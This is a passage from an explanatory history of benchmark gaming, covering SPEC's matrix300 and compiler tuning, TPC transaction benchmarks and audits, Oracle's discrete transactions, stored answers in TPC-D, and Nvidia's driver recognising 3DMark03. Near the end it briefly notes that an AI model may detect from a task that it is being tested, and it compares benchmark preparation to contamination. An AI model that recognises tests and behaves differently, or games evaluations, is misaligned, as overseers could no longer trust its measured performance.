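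The geometric mean limited how much one program could raise the overall score. If ten programs have equal ratios and one becomes ten times as fast, the arithmetic mean rises by 90% and the geometric mean by 26%. But many buyers looked at a separate score for the floating-point programs, and matrix300 was one of only six. A fivefold speedup on matrix300 raised that score by 31%, and a tenfold speedup raised it by 47%.

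In the detailed results for the IBM 550 with the improved compiler, matrix300 had a ratio of 730, while the other programs ranged from just over 30 to just over 140. SPEC's licence required sellers to disclose all ten figures whenever they quoted a SPECmark. However, Michael Slater (1992), who wrote for the chip-industry newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, complained in *The Trouble with Benchmarks* that sellers often ignored this rule, especially when announcing new chips. He gave Sun's SuperSPARC as a recent example.

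Hough proposed showing the spread in the headline score, so that "15..21" would mean a worst ratio of 15 and a geometric mean of 21. He thought users were much more likely to experience the worst ratio than the best. On most machines, speeding up matrix300 would have raised only the second number, but SPEC kept the plain geometric mean.

### A legitimate optimisation with a misleading result

Mashey ranks the ways of raising a benchmark score from sensible to dishonest. At the sensible end, engineers run a benchmark, notice that their compiler handles some common operation badly, and fix the compiler. Near the dishonest end, a FORTRAN compiler searched programs for the name "DONGARRA". If it found the name, it treated the program as Linpack, a benchmark by Jack Dongarra, and produced perfect code for it. Mashey puts matrix300 on the legitimate side because compilers had become fundamentally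 better and the benchmark happened to be unusually easy for them.

Cache blocking also passes the test that Weicker had applied to Dhrystone, because a compiler that uses it properly still produces correct code for every program. Case (1995) noted in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* that the new results were relevant to sites that did a lot of work like matrix300's, so a ban on cache blocking would have penalized a technique with real uses.

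The matrix300 speedup counted too much toward the SPECmark. Most programs that multiply matrices do other things as well. If a program spends a fifth of its time on matrix multiplication and that part becomes 7.3 times as fast, the running time falls from 100 seconds to 80 + 20 / 7.3, or about 83 seconds. The program is then 21% faster, whereas matrix300 was more than seven times as fast. A program that doesn't multiply matrices gains nothing, but the computer's SPECmark still rose by over 20%.

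SPEC might have foreseen this. It had set out to use real applications, and Dixit describes short extracts of this type, which engineers call kernels, as "prone to attack by compilers". Like the first version of Dhrystone, matrix300 did not report any numerical results. Hough pointed out that a compiler could legitimately have deleted the whole computation as dead code, though nobody had yet dared to do it. The input was also written into the program, so an aggressive enough compiler could have worked out most of the answers before the program ran.

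### The 1992 suite and its lower scores

SPEC replaced the suite in January 1992, a little over two years after releasing it, with SPEC92, which had six integer and 14 floating-point programs. It dropped matrix300. SPEC cited the effect of KAP and also explained that some machines now finished the program in under six seconds, which made timing errors more important. Other programs in the suite still multiplied matrices as part of a larger job. All 20 programs now read their input from disk files, so a compiler could no longer compute the results beforehand.

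The members also voted not to define a SPECmark92, although the old SPECmark was popular. They considered integer and floating-point work too different to combine, so each machine received two scores, SPECint92 and SPECfp92. SPECfp92 covered 14 programs, so a tenfold gain on one would raise the score by 18%, compared with 47% under the old suite.

Floating-point scores fell sharply, though by very different amounts. These figures come from Dixit's tables:

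| Machine | SPECfp89 | SPECfp92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM POWERstation 560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% |
| HP 9000/750 | 116.1 | 75.0 | −35% |
| Sun SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |

None of these machines had become slower. The IBM machine appeared 5.2 times as fast as the Sun on the old floating-point programs but 3.8 times as fast on the new ones. Integer scores changed much less, with the IBM's falling by 4% and the Sun's staying level.

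Matrix300 probably explains much but not all of the difference, because SPEC also added nine new floating-point programs. IBM's slightly older model 550, which had a SPECfp89 of 123, gives some idea of the size of the effect. If that score included the matrix300 ratio of 730, the other five programs had a geometric mean of about 86, which is 30% below the full score.

SPEC92 was a better guide to ordinary programs, but it still demanded less of the memory system than many real workloads do. In *Cache Performance of the SPEC92 Benchmark Suite*, Gee, Hill and colleagues simulated caches of many sizes and counted how often each program needed something that was not in the cache. This was especially rare for the integer programs, partly because each SPEC program runs alone, without other users' programs competing for space. The paper also reports that some designers were choosing machine features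 to maximise SPEC scores, even when this might slow down more realistic work.

### Sellers keep the higher numbers

Sellers could keep quoting scores from the old suite even if SPEC withdrew its support. In September 1992, eight months after the suite was replaced, Case found that SPEC89 numbers were still very popular with sellers "because they are usually higher". He advised buyers to be careful until the new suite had completely taken over.

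Slater reported that IBM, in press releases for its fastest workstation, highlighted the machine's old composite SPECmark of 100.3. The figure was genuine, but it was higher than either of the scores SPEC now recommended. The machine's floating-point score had dropped from 160.9 on the old suite to 93.6 on the new one, and its integer score was below 50.

Sun quoted only SPEC92 results for its new SPARCstation 10. Slater praised this but noticed an ulterior motive. Sun had never sped up matrix300 as much as its rivals had, so the new suite made its machines look better. The episode supports Mashey's view that SPEC could rely on competition to some extent, because Sun had a commercial reason to promote the more accurate score. But companies that had gained from SPEC89 had an equally good reason to keep using it, and comparing one company's SPEC89 score with another's SPEC92 score would have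 badly misled a buyer.

### Base and peak results

The competition between compilers continued after SPEC removed matrix300. Sellers began to compile each of the 20 programs with its own compiler options, after long experiments to find the best combination. Few customers would go to that much trouble for their own software. SPEC responded with baseline rules, which it described as an attempt to limit the use of "esoteric compiler technology".

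At first the rules had little effect. SPEC adopted parts of a proposal from HP, and Tech Monitor reported that sellers would have to publish a baseline result beside every fully tuned one. SPEC then weakened the requirement, so sellers only had to make baseline results available. Tech Monitor later reported that the newsletter *BenchPress* had looked for baseline results in press releases and product announcements after half a year and found none.

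The next suite, SPEC95, made the baseline result compulsory and the tuned result optional. Under the suite's rules (SPEC, 1994), for a baseline result, now usually called a base result, the tester must use the same compiler and the same options, in the same order, for all programs written in a given language. SPEC95 allowed at most four optimisation options. SPEC admitted in *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* that this number was arbitrary and said it was meant to discourage unmanageably long lists. For a tuned result, called a peak result, the tester may choose different options for each program.

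Base results also exclude assertion flags, which a programmer uses to tell the compiler to assume that a program has some property, for example that two variables never refer to the same place in memory. The compiler can then optimise more aggressively, but the program may crash or give wrong answers if the assumption is false. Weicker had objected to a similar option, the "Dhrystone switch". SPEC allowed assertion flags in peak results but required them to work correctly for a wider class of programs than its own benchmarks.

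The rules still let companies advertise a peak result without the base result. A company that submitted a peak result to SPEC's newsletter had to submit a base result with it. If it published the peak result elsewhere, it had to supply the base result only when somebody asked.

Even so, the first SPEC95 results were encouraging. In *First SPEC95 Results Pump Up HP, IBM*, Linley Gwennap reported that DEC, IBM and Sun had published only base results. Where companies published both base and individually tuned results, the tuning usually added less than 10%. The exception was Intel's floating-point result for the Pentium, which rose by 28%. Tuning nearly doubled the speed of one program and tripled that of another. Gwennap thought other companies might also find larger gains over time.

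The Pentium's scores show why a buyer needs to know whether a seller is quoting a base or a peak result. IBM's PowerPC 601 had a base score of 2.97, 25% higher than the Pentium's 2.37. Tuning raised the Pentium's score to a peak of about 3.03, so anyone who compared that with IBM's base score would have concluded that the Pentium was slightly faster.

A base result is the better guide for people who compile their own programs with a few recommended options, as most do. A peak result shows specialists roughly what they might gain by spending days tuning one important program. People who buy their software ready-made depend on how carefully its developers compiled it. For them, a large gap between the two results means that the machine's speed depends heavily on tuning the developers may not have done.

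## Transaction benchmarks and the rules of the TPC

SPEC's suites measure the speed of a processor, its memory and its compiler. A bank buying a computer system wants to know how many withdrawals and deposits the whole system, including its disks and database software, can handle each second, and at what price. Each withdrawal is a transaction, a group of changes that the database must make completely or not at all. In the early 1980s sellers quoted speeds in transactions per second (tps), but they had no common definition of a transaction.

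### TP1 and DebitCredit

In 1973 a large bank wanted to connect 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts to one system that could handle 100 transactions a second at peak times. One company bid $5 million and another bid $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 for each transaction per second. Jim Gray, a database researcher, turned the bank's requirements into a benchmark code-named TP1 inside IBM. Other companies later adopted it but left out the terminals, the network and the time users spend thinking, which made their scores higher than a real system could reach.

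Gray and about two dozen colleagues published a fuller version, DebitCredit, in the trade magazine *Datamation* on 1 April 1985. They signed the paper, *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (1985), "Anon Et Al". In a later review, Gray (1999) explained that this saved them from having to get the approval of lawyers at IBM, DEC and several other employers. One DebitCredit transaction has these steps:

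```
read a message from the teller's terminal
update the customer's account
add a line to the history file
update the teller's record
update the branch's record
send a reply to the terminal
commit (make the changes permanent)
```

The score is the highest number of these transactions per second that a system can sustain while 95% of them take less than one second. Without that limit, a seller could raise the score by letting requests wait and processing them in efficient batches.

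Sellers also had to state a price, defined as the five-year cost of the hardware, software and maintenance in the machine room. This made it harder to advertise the speed of a large system next to the price of a small one. Gray and his colleagues estimated that this price covered only about a fifth of the full cost of owning a system, since it left out staff, terminals and communication lines. They chose this measure because anyone could work it out from a price list.

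The database had to grow in proportion to the score. A teller starts a transaction every 100 seconds on average, so 100 tps requires 10,000 tellers, as at the original bank. A seller claiming 10 tps could use a bank a tenth that size, but one claiming 1,000 tps needed 100 million accounts. DeWitt and Levine explain in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that Gray wanted to stop sellers from shrinking the database until it fit in memory. At 100 bytes each, the original 10 million accounts took up a gigabyte, while computers of the time typically had two to four megabytes of main memory. The rule also kept the test from becoming too short for fast computers, as matrix300 later became.

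Unlike SPEC's programs, DebitCredit was only a written description of what a system had to do. A seller could use any computer, database and programming language. The paper gave results for five real systems under invented names:

| System | Transactions per second | Cost per tps |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mean | 400 | $40,000 |
| Fast | 100 | $60,000 |
| Good | 50 | $80,000 |
| Common | 15 | $150,000 |
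| Funny | 1 | $400,000 |

The sellers had measured these systems themselves, and customers typically reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed. Gray and his colleagues suspected that the results differed because sellers tuned their systems perfectly while customers were busy getting theirs to work.

### Why a good specification made the claims worse

DebitCredit was a better benchmark than TP1, but it did not make sellers' claims better. Kim Shanley, who ran the organisation that eventually took charge of these tests, writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (1998) that sellers often deleted key requirements to improve their results. They still called the test DebitCredit, and the name gave their figures some authority. Each seller wrote its own version of the program, so a reader could not tell from the score which requirements the seller had kept.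 A company that followed the whole specification would look slow next to one that had dropped the terminals.

Results had to come from the sellers, and outsiders could rarely check the figures. After an earlier academic benchmark embarrassed the database companies, all the major ones except IBM added a licence clause that forbade customers to publish test results without permission. People in the industry named it the DeWitt clause, after one of the academics behind the benchmark.

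To make its claims more credible, the computer maker Tandem had parts of its DebitCredit test audited in March 1987 by the consulting firm of Edgar Codd and Chris Date, two leading database experts. It included the auditors' letter in its *NonStop SQL Benchmark Workbook* (1987). Other sellers were less open about their tests. Tech Monitor described a "benchmarking cold war" between DEC and IBM, in which IBM was still waiting for DEC to explain how it had obtained its figures, in a report DEC had promised the year before.

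The industry analyst Omri Serlin campaigned for a body to supervise the tests. On 10 August 1988 he persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), shortly before SPEC was founded.

### TPC-A and the full disclosure report

The TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It kept DebitCredit's transaction but relaxed the time limit, requiring 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds. Testers had to simulate ten terminals for each transaction per second of throughput and include the terminals in the system's price.

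TPC-A also had stricter tests of whether the database handled data safely. A database can run faster by skipping the work that protects data in a crash or keeps transactions from interfering with each other. The rules therefore required four properties, known as ACID. Atomicity means that a transaction happens completely or not at all, and consistency means that it leaves the data in a valid state. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from corrupting each other's results, and durability means that committed changes survive a failure. Gray wrote this part of the rules. According to DeWitt and Levine, the durability tests uncovered countless bugs, even in products that seemed mature. Finding these bugs helped customers regardless of how their systems scored.

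The TPC required a full disclosure report with every result to end arguments over what a seller had run. The report gives the configuration, price and procedure in enough detail for others to repeat the test. The appendices to Silicon Graphics' *TPC Benchmark A Full Disclosure*, for example, include the operating system and database settings, the storage calculations, price quotations from other companies and the source code of the program that simulated the terminals.

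Few customers had the equipment or the skill to repeat such a test, and DeWitt and Levine write that customers essentially never match the sellers' results. The reports were more useful to competitors looking for violations.

### Challenges and fair use

At first, a competitor who found a violation had nowhere to take the complaint. During 1990 and 1991, the TPC gave the job of handling complaints to its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only advised on technical matters. A company or a member of the public can challenge a published result. The board investigates and recommends a decision, and then the full council votes. If the council finds a significant violation, it removes the result from the official list at once.

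The members judge each other's results, so the process depends on companies that compete with the accused. It did lead to withdrawals. Hal Berenson of DEC, whose Rdb database competed with Oracle's, wrote in a July 1993 Usenet post that challenges happened all the time and that several sellers had withdrawn results. DEC itself had withdrawn an Rdb result after the TPC clarified a technical rule. By then the tested configuration was obsolete, and a new audited test would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

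A result that satisfied every rule could still appear in a misleading advertisement. By the spring of 1991, several companies were running aggressive campaigns based on their TPC scores, and people in the industry used the word "benchmarketing" for advertising that claimed more than the results supported. In June 1991 the TPC adopted fair-use rules that required accuracy, openness and care in publicity. The TPC could fine a company or order it to retract a claim. The specification for TPC-C, a later benchmark, requires anyone who quotes a score to also give the price per transaction and the date the system goes on sale.

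Shanley judged that the policy had mostly stopped companies from claiming results they didn't have. Journalists and market researchers still thought the TPC was too lenient on exaggeration, which is harder to police because a seller can choose a flattering comparison without stating anything false.

The price rules had loopholes too. TPC-A systems needed thousands of terminals, so a cheap terminal greatly lowered the price per transaction. According to Computer Business Review, some sellers made low-cost terminals just for the tests. François Raab, the technical editor of TPC-C, recalls in his chapter *TPC-C* that every seller ended up pricing the cheapest terminal on the market. In 1995 the TPC removed terminals from the TPC-C price. Gray's paper had also left them out of its price measure ten years earlier.

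### Oracle's discrete transactions

In June 1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, along with much higher TPC scores. On DEC's VAX 6000-560 computer, the score on TPC-B, a variant of TPC-A without terminals or a network, rose from 153 to 315 tps. Charles Levine, who then worked for Oracle's competitor Tandem, pointed out one reason in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992). Oracle had added a special type of transaction and used it in the tests.

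In an ordinary Oracle transaction, the database saves the old values before it changes any data, so that it can restore them if the transaction fails. It also uses them to give a long-running report a consistent view of the data as it stood when the report began. In a discrete transaction, the database keeps the changes in a separate area of memory and applies them all at commit. If the transaction fails, the database discards the changes. It has less work to do because it never saves the old values.

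This speed came with severe restrictions. A discrete transaction can't read its own changes, and it can change each block (the unit in which the database stores groups of records) only once. A discrete transaction that moves money between two accounts therefore fails if both accounts are in the same block. A long report on all the balances stops with an error if it reaches an account that a discrete transaction has changed since the report started, because the old balance no longer exists. Levine pointed out that running long reports alongside updates was one of Oracle's main selling points.

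The TPC-A transaction fitted these restrictions almost perfectly, because it changes one account, one teller and one branch and adds one line to the history, but Oracle still needed a workaround to read the customer's new balance. Levine acknowledged that Oracle 7 had other improvements, including a faster way to find an account, so discrete transactions did not produce the whole gain from 153 to 315.

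In April 1993 the Standish Group, a small consulting firm in Massachusetts, accused Oracle of adding the feature only to inflate its scores. According to Tech Monitor, the firm believed that very few, if any, users could build real applications with it. The accusation also affected computer makers such as IBM and HP, which had published results with Oracle's database. Tech Monitor reported that Oracle sued the firm for defamation and trade libel.

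Oracle argued that it had followed the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials. Berenson agreed, although he worked for a competitor. He wrote that several parties had searched hard for a violation and that the TPC had rejected the one formal challenge. He also doubted that anyone could write a fair rule against such features. For example, Rdb had tuning options that helped only systems with very many updates, and he did not consider those specials. A rule could make sellers prove that customers used a feature, but he asked whether that would take one customer or ten.

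Gus Bjorklund of Progress Software, another database company, noted in *Re: Oracle and discrete transactions* (1992) that the technique resembled a feature of IMS, an older IBM system. The technique was useful for short updates to a few records, though hard to program. Years after the dispute, Oracle's manual *Oracle8 Tuning* (1997) still recommended it to sophisticated users. The manual's example was a library lending a book, a short transaction that a real organisation might run thousands of times a day.

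The critics' best evidence was the apparent lack of users. One critic in *Re: Discreet transactions?* (1994) had never met anyone who used the feature. In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), Berenson wrote that he had been incensed because DEC could not think of a real application for it. DEC had also added features to Rdb because of the TPC's tests, but only features that some class of real applications could use. Oracle eventually dropped the setting that switched on discrete transactions, and O'Reilly's *DISCRETE_TRANSACTIONS_ENABLED* lists it as obsolete from Oracle8i onwards.

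### The ban on benchmark specials

The TPC changed its rules in September 1993 without ever deciding whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. The new Clause 0.2 bans any product, technology or price whose main purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments".

The clause deals with Berenson's objection by asking for a judgement on all the evidence. No single fact has to settle the matter, and the council does not need certainty. It has to decide whether the greater part of the evidence points to a special. The 2010 edition lists questions to consider, including these:

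- Is the feature generally available, documented and supported?
- Do its restrictions limit its use beyond TPC benchmarks?
- Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark?
- Does it require uncommon sophistication from users?
- Do customers in the relevant market use it, and how many?

Discrete transactions do badly on most of these criteria. Oracle documented them, though poorly in Standish's view, and they were part of the ordinary product. But they suited TPC-A unusually well, their restrictions ruled out many common transactions, and programmers using them had to know how the database arranged its records on disk. The library example in the manual counts in Oracle's favour, though a customer using the feature would be stronger evidence. Most of the evidence supports the critics, but Oracle could fairly object to being judged by a rule that did not exist when it ran the tests.

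The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its feature against the clause and withdrew all of its results by October. The TPC thus got rid of the disputed scores without a ruling, about two years after Oracle began advertising them.

### Certified auditors

Challenges began only after a seller had published a result. Even if the TPC later removed it, the seller had already gained publicity and its competitors had lost sales. The TPC therefore made audits compulsory in September and December 1993, having previously only recommended them. A TPC-certified auditor now has to approve every test before the seller can publish the result.

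For example, Raab audited a test by the computer maker Data General in 1997. Data General's *TPC-D FDR* (1997) names him and gives a five-year cost of $581,046. It also states that the price cannot include individually negotiated discounts and that readers can tell the TPC if they cannot buy the system on those terms.

Audits alone would not have prevented the dispute over discrete transactions, because auditors had already approved the Oracle results that Standish attacked. An auditor checks only whether a test followed the rules, so the TPC needed Clause 0.2 as well. SPEC has no auditors and relies on its members to review one another's results.

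All this made the results expensive. According to Computer Business Review, one publishable result in the mid-1990s could cost more than $1 million and occupy a team of top engineers for several months. The computer maker Sequent spent about $6 million a year on benchmarks. Large companies could afford more tuning than small ones, and nobody had to publish a bad result. Shanley told the magazine that members had discussed making publication compulsory but had not found a workable way to do it. The official results reliably recorded what each system had done, but they were a selection of each seller's best work.

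The same article reports conflicting evidence on whether buyers cared about benchmarks. Most of the 367 computing executives surveyed by the Standish Group called all benchmarks unimportant, but more than 70% of respondents to a *Computerworld* survey found them useful and relevant. Standish was hardly neutral after its quarrel with Oracle, and a computer magazine's readers may be more interested in benchmarks than most buyers are.

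### From 33 to 3,692 transactions per second

The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 tps at $25,500 per tps. The highest ever was 3,692 tps at $4,873. The top score had risen about 112 times, and the cost per transaction had fallen to about a fifth. Shanley wrote that the real performance of transaction systems had not increased nearly as much, and gave four reasons for the rise:

1. The first result on a new benchmark is usually for "bragging rights", and engineers have barely tuned the system.
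2. Hardware and software really did become faster.
3. The benchmark revealed bottlenecks in the products, which the sellers fixed.
4. The sellers learned from each other how best to run the benchmark.

Customers benefited from the second and third but gained much less from the first and fourth, because few could tune their own systems as thoroughly. Shanley didn't estimate how much each contributed.

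At $25,500 per tps, the first system cost about $840,000. The record system cost about $18 million, or 21 times as much, so most of the rise in the top score came with a much bigger purchase. A customer with a fixed budget got about five times as many transactions for the money.

Some of the improvements were useful well beyond the benchmark. The database company Sybase introduced stored procedures, which let a programmer keep the steps of a transaction inside the database. A DebitCredit transaction then needed one exchange of messages between the application and the database instead of four. This gave Sybase a significant lead until its competitors copied the idea. Berenson estimated in 1993 that the competition over TPC-A and TPC-B had made simple queries, crash recovery and disk access about ten times as efficient, and that nearly every customer had benefited. He thought these gains were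 ending because sellers had "cracked" the benchmarks by tuning their systems to them.

TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A, supports his view that the old test no longer separated systems in a useful way. It imitates a wholesale supplier and mixes five kinds of transaction, such as new orders, payments and deliveries. Raab lists early results for computers that had scores on both:

| Machine | TPC-A (per second) | TPC-C (new orders per minute) |
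|---|---|---|
| IBM RS/6000 570 | 128.5 | 356 |
| HP 9000 H40 | 74.9 | 407 |

The IBM machine was 71% faster on TPC-A, but the HP machine was 14% faster on TPC-C. A buyer with a varied workload who relied on TPC-A, the simpler test, would probably have chosen the wrong computer. The TPC retired TPC-A in 1995.

### TPC-D and the answers stored in advance

Companies also use databases for decision support, which means answering questions about their business, such as which products sold best in each region. A single query may have to read most of the database and can run for hours. DeWitt and Levine argue that the big database companies neglected such queries during ten years of competition over DebitCredit and its descendants, and that this neglect let Teradata, a specialist, dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

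TPC-D, the TPC's benchmark for decision support, had 17 complex queries and two operations that changed the data. The first result appeared in December 1995. Sellers knew all the queries in advance, because the specification was public. A small example shows why that became a problem. Suppose that a company's database contains these sales:

| Country | Year | Product | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
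| France | 1994 | Pens | 200 |
| France | 1994 | Paper | 300 |
| France | 1995 | Pens | 250 |
| Japan | 1994 | Pens | 400 |
| Japan | 1994 | Paper | 150 |
| Japan | 1995 | Pens | 350 |

A query asks for each country's revenue in 1994. The database reads all six rows, picks out the four from 1994 and adds them up, which gives 500 for France and 550 for Japan. But if an engineer knows that this question is coming, the database can store the totals when it loads the data:

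| Country | Year | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1994 | 500 |
| France | 1995 | 250 |
| Japan | 1994 | 550 |
| Japan | 1995 | 350 |

This second table is a materialized view. When a user runs the original query, the database automatically reads the answer from the view, without any change to the query. The view saves almost nothing in this example, but with a billion sales in 25 countries over seven years, the database would read the view's 175 rows instead of a billion.

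If somebody asks for the revenue from pens, the database has to go back to the full table, because the view does not separate the products. A materialized view therefore speeds up the questions its designer expected. In TPC-D, a view's designer could expect all 17 questions and so prepare for the test, much as contamination prepares an AI model for one.

### Oracle's million-dollar challenge

At the Comdex trade fair in November 1998, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, used one of these queries to attack Microsoft. An Oracle database had answered Query 5 of TPC-D on one terabyte of data in about 71 seconds. Ellison offered $1 million to anyone who could get Microsoft's SQL Server 7.0 to answer it in less than 100 times as long, or about two hours. Oracle had used a 64-processor Sun computer that cost $9.7 million. It had also used materialized views, and SQL Server had no equivalent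 to these that the TPC-D rules allowed.

In January 1999, IBM, which the challenge had not targeted, answered the query in less than a second. Its system cost $6.1 million, ESJ reported in *A Benchmark Battle Broadens*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told ESJ that the comparison was essentially meaningless because only a handful of sites in the world needed such a large query.

Microsoft replied after the contest had closed. Working with HP, it got the answer in 1.075 seconds on a four-processor server that cost about $600,000. In *All's Fair?*, Otey (1999) notes that this was not a real TPC-D test either. Microsoft had used OLAP Services, a separate product for storing totals in advance, which TPC-D did not allow. It described its query as answering the "same business problem". Otey considered the reply fair enough, because Oracle had followed the benchmark's rules while defeating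 its purpose of testing unexpected questions.

Microsoft's machine was about 66 times as fast as Oracle's at a sixteenth of the price, but these figures are a very poor measure of the two machines. Once a database has stored all or most of the answer to a query, the query time mainly reflects how much work somebody did beforehand.

### The split into TPC-H and TPC-R

Clause 0.2 did not solve this problem, because many companies do run the same reports every week and benefit from storing the totals. In *TPC Benchmark Status* (1999), Shanley explains that the council came to see TPC-D as one benchmark for two situations. In February 1999 the council decided to split the benchmark, and the members approved the plan by the required two-thirds majority.

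TPC-H represents ad hoc queries, which users write as the need arises, so testers are not allowed to store the answers in advance. TPC-R represented regular business reports and allowed stored answers. Both used the same database, but the TPC warned against comparing their scores. The TPC also gave each benchmark a single main score, because sellers and buyers had found TPC-D's two scores confusing.

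TPC-R attracted little interest, and the TPC withdrew it in January 2006. TPC-H lasted much longer but had its own weaknesses. Raghunath Nambiar of HP and Meikel Poess of Oracle wrote in *The Making of TPC-DS* that engineers still knew its few queries beforehand and could tune their software to them, even without storing the answers. The ban on summary tables also made the test less realistic, since actual data warehouses contain them.

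TPC-DS, a proposed new benchmark, has 99 queries whose details vary at random. It divides an imaginary retailer's data into two parts: catalogue sales, which represent regular reports, and shop and web sales, which represent unplanned queries. Testers may store summaries only for the catalogue sales, so one benchmark could cover both uses without letting them prepare every answer.

### The life cycle of a benchmark and its value to customers

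Shanley thought that TPC-D had followed a predictable cycle, in which a new benchmark exposes common performance problems and sellers fix the easy ones first. Once only the hard ones are left, the benchmark has to change to keep driving improvement. Raab saw a later stage of this cycle in TPC-C. By about 1998 the easy improvements were gone, but scores kept rising as quickly as before because engineers turned to larger hardware and optimised for the benchmark rather than for real operations. A rapidly rising score may therefore be a sign that a benchmark is becoming less useful.

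Sellers' efforts to win could still leave customers with better products. Serge Rielau, a developer of IBM's DB2 database, wrote in a comment on Monash's *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009) that Oracle and IBM had raced to release materialized views first, largely to improve their TPC-D scores. The feature made the benchmark obsolete within months. But Rielau wrote that developers dislike writing code nobody will use, and that they used the competition to get funding for features they believed in. A later contest over TPC-C led IBM to fund a faster version of the part of DB2 that records changes.

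Rielau was defending his own work, but materialized views are good evidence for his argument because they help any company that asks the same questions repeatedly. The decision-support specialists whom the TPC consulted said that database administrators normally prepare the common queries, and that the answers then lead users to ask new questions that nobody has prepared for. Discrete transactions came from the same kind of competition but benefited customers much less. Industry analyst Curt Monash accepted that TPC-A and TPC-B had driven product development in the 1990s, when he advised companies to improve their scores or face a severe disadvantage. He knew of little practical benefit from TPC-H.

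### TPC benchmarks today

ITBusiness.ca reported that Sun had stopped publishing TPC-C results in 2001 and planned to return for a newer benchmark, TPC-E. TPC-C's simulated warehouse seemed dated by the time TPC-E arrived, and the newer benchmark simulated a brokerage firm instead.

TPC workloads are widely used outside the official results. HammerDB, a free testing program, offers TPROC-C, a workload derived from TPC-C that anyone can run. *How to understand TPC-C tpmC and TPROC-C NOPM* (2024), published by HammerDB, reports more confusion than ever among people comparing such scores and explains what to expect from current hardware. Under the TPC's rules, an official TPC-C score can be compared only with other official scores from the same revision of the benchmark. It is unclear how many sellers still paid for audited results in 2025 and 2026. A derived workload gives people a realistic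 test at little cost, but without an auditor, a verified price or a board that can withdraw a false claim.

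## PC and phone benchmarks that products recognised or rivals disowned

Reviewers who advise PC and phone buyers can't afford audited tests like the TPC's, so they use benchmarks that anyone can download and run. The owners distribute most of these as binaries, which are programs already compiled into machine instructions. Case noted in 1992 that this was possible for PCs because they all used the same processor architecture, whereas SPEC had to supply source code.

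Sellers can't game a benchmark distributed as a compiled binary by searching for the best compiler options for each program, as they did with SPEC's suites. But every reviewer runs the same file, so a seller's software can easily recognise it. The benchmark's owner also chooses the compiler for everybody, and that choice may favour one make of processor.

### How Nvidia's driver recognised 3DMark03

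3DMark03 was a graphics benchmark from Futuremark. It rendered four imitation games, and a faster graphics card earned a higher score. The score also depended on the driver, the program that the card's maker writes to translate an application's instructions for the card.

Card makers helped fund 3DMark03 by paying to join Futuremark's beta programme, which gave them early versions. Nvidia, one of the two leading makers, left the programme and criticised the new test. According to the forum thread *Nvidia Against 3D Mark 2003*, it complained that the first game was unrealistically simple and that the test used features that its competitor ATI promoted but few games at the time needed. TechSpot reported that Futuremark hid results from three Nvidia drivers because the drivers were officially optimised for 3DMark03 and Futuremark could not verify them.

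In May 2003 the websites ExtremeTech and Beyond3D reported that Nvidia's cards drew parts of the test strangely. The first clues came from a version for programme members that let users move the camera freely instead of along its usual fixed path. When testers looked elsewhere in the fourth game, the sky ended abruptly just outside the normal view. Nvidia's driver had added clipping planes, boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing, so the card didn't have to draw the rest of the sky. This is safe only if the camera's path is known in advance, and in a real game the player controls the camera.

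Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) lists eight ways in which the driver recognised parts of the test. For example, when it recognised the loading screen, it ignored an instruction to clear the memory in which the card prepares each image. In the fourth game, it recognised the small program that drew the water and apparently replaced it with a faster one. This more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems. The new water looked similar but not identical to the original.

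### Disguising the test

Futuremark changed the benchmark slightly to measure how much the driver gained from recognising the test. In most cases it only had to swap two registers in the code, which affected neither the image nor the amount of work. The driver no longer recognised the test, and the score of a GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679.

Futuremark called this a 24.1% drop, but the score fell by 19.4%; the original score was 24.1% higher than the corrected one. The score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro fell by only 1.9%, almost all of it in the fourth game, where ATI's driver also seemed to recognise the test. ATI said it had reordered some instructions without changing the image, and promised to remove the optimisation.

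The same method works for other products:

1. Run the public benchmark on the device and record the score.
2. Make a copy that does the same work but has a different name or trivial changes to its code.
3. Run the copy on the same device with the same settings.
4. Compare the scores. If they differ by more than repeated runs normally do, the device has probably recognised the public version.

A general improvement speeds up both copies equally, so only special treatment produces a gap. Futuremark allowed for a 3% margin of error. The tester doesn't need to see the driver's code to find a gap, but can't tell from the gap alone what the driver has done, because ATI's harmless reordering and Nvidia's missing sky would both produce one.

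Testers had caught ATI in a similar way in 2001. They changed "Quake" to "Quack" in *Quake III*'s program file, and ATI's card then drew the game more slowly but with sharper surfaces. Futuremark argued that cheating is harder to expose in real games, because game developers rarely share their code and have no business reason to investigate. The *Quake III* case suggests that outsiders don't need a developer's help to detect that a driver recognises a game, though they may need it to find out exactly what the driver changed.

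Disguising a benchmark may work only for a time. Futuremark released its altered test to the public and acknowledged that new drivers might recognise that version too. The method also assumes that a product detects a benchmark by its name or code, whereas an AI model may detect from the task itself that it is being tested.

### Futuremark withdraws the word "cheat"

Less than two weeks after the audit, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint press release. In the text that Hartware reproduced, Futuremark called Nvidia's driver design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat".

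Futuremark's explanation had some merit, because graphics chips had become programmable and each design had its own fastest way of doing a job. According to The Register's *FutureMark* (2003), ATI's best chip calculated with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could switch between several formats, including 16-bit and 32-bit. Game developers could write separate code for each chip. Futuremark already supplied different versions of a processor test for AMD and Intel.

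This argument could justify replacing the water program with one better suited to Nvidia's chip, if the image stayed the same, but not the clipping planes, which would have left holes in the scenery of any game where the player could look around.

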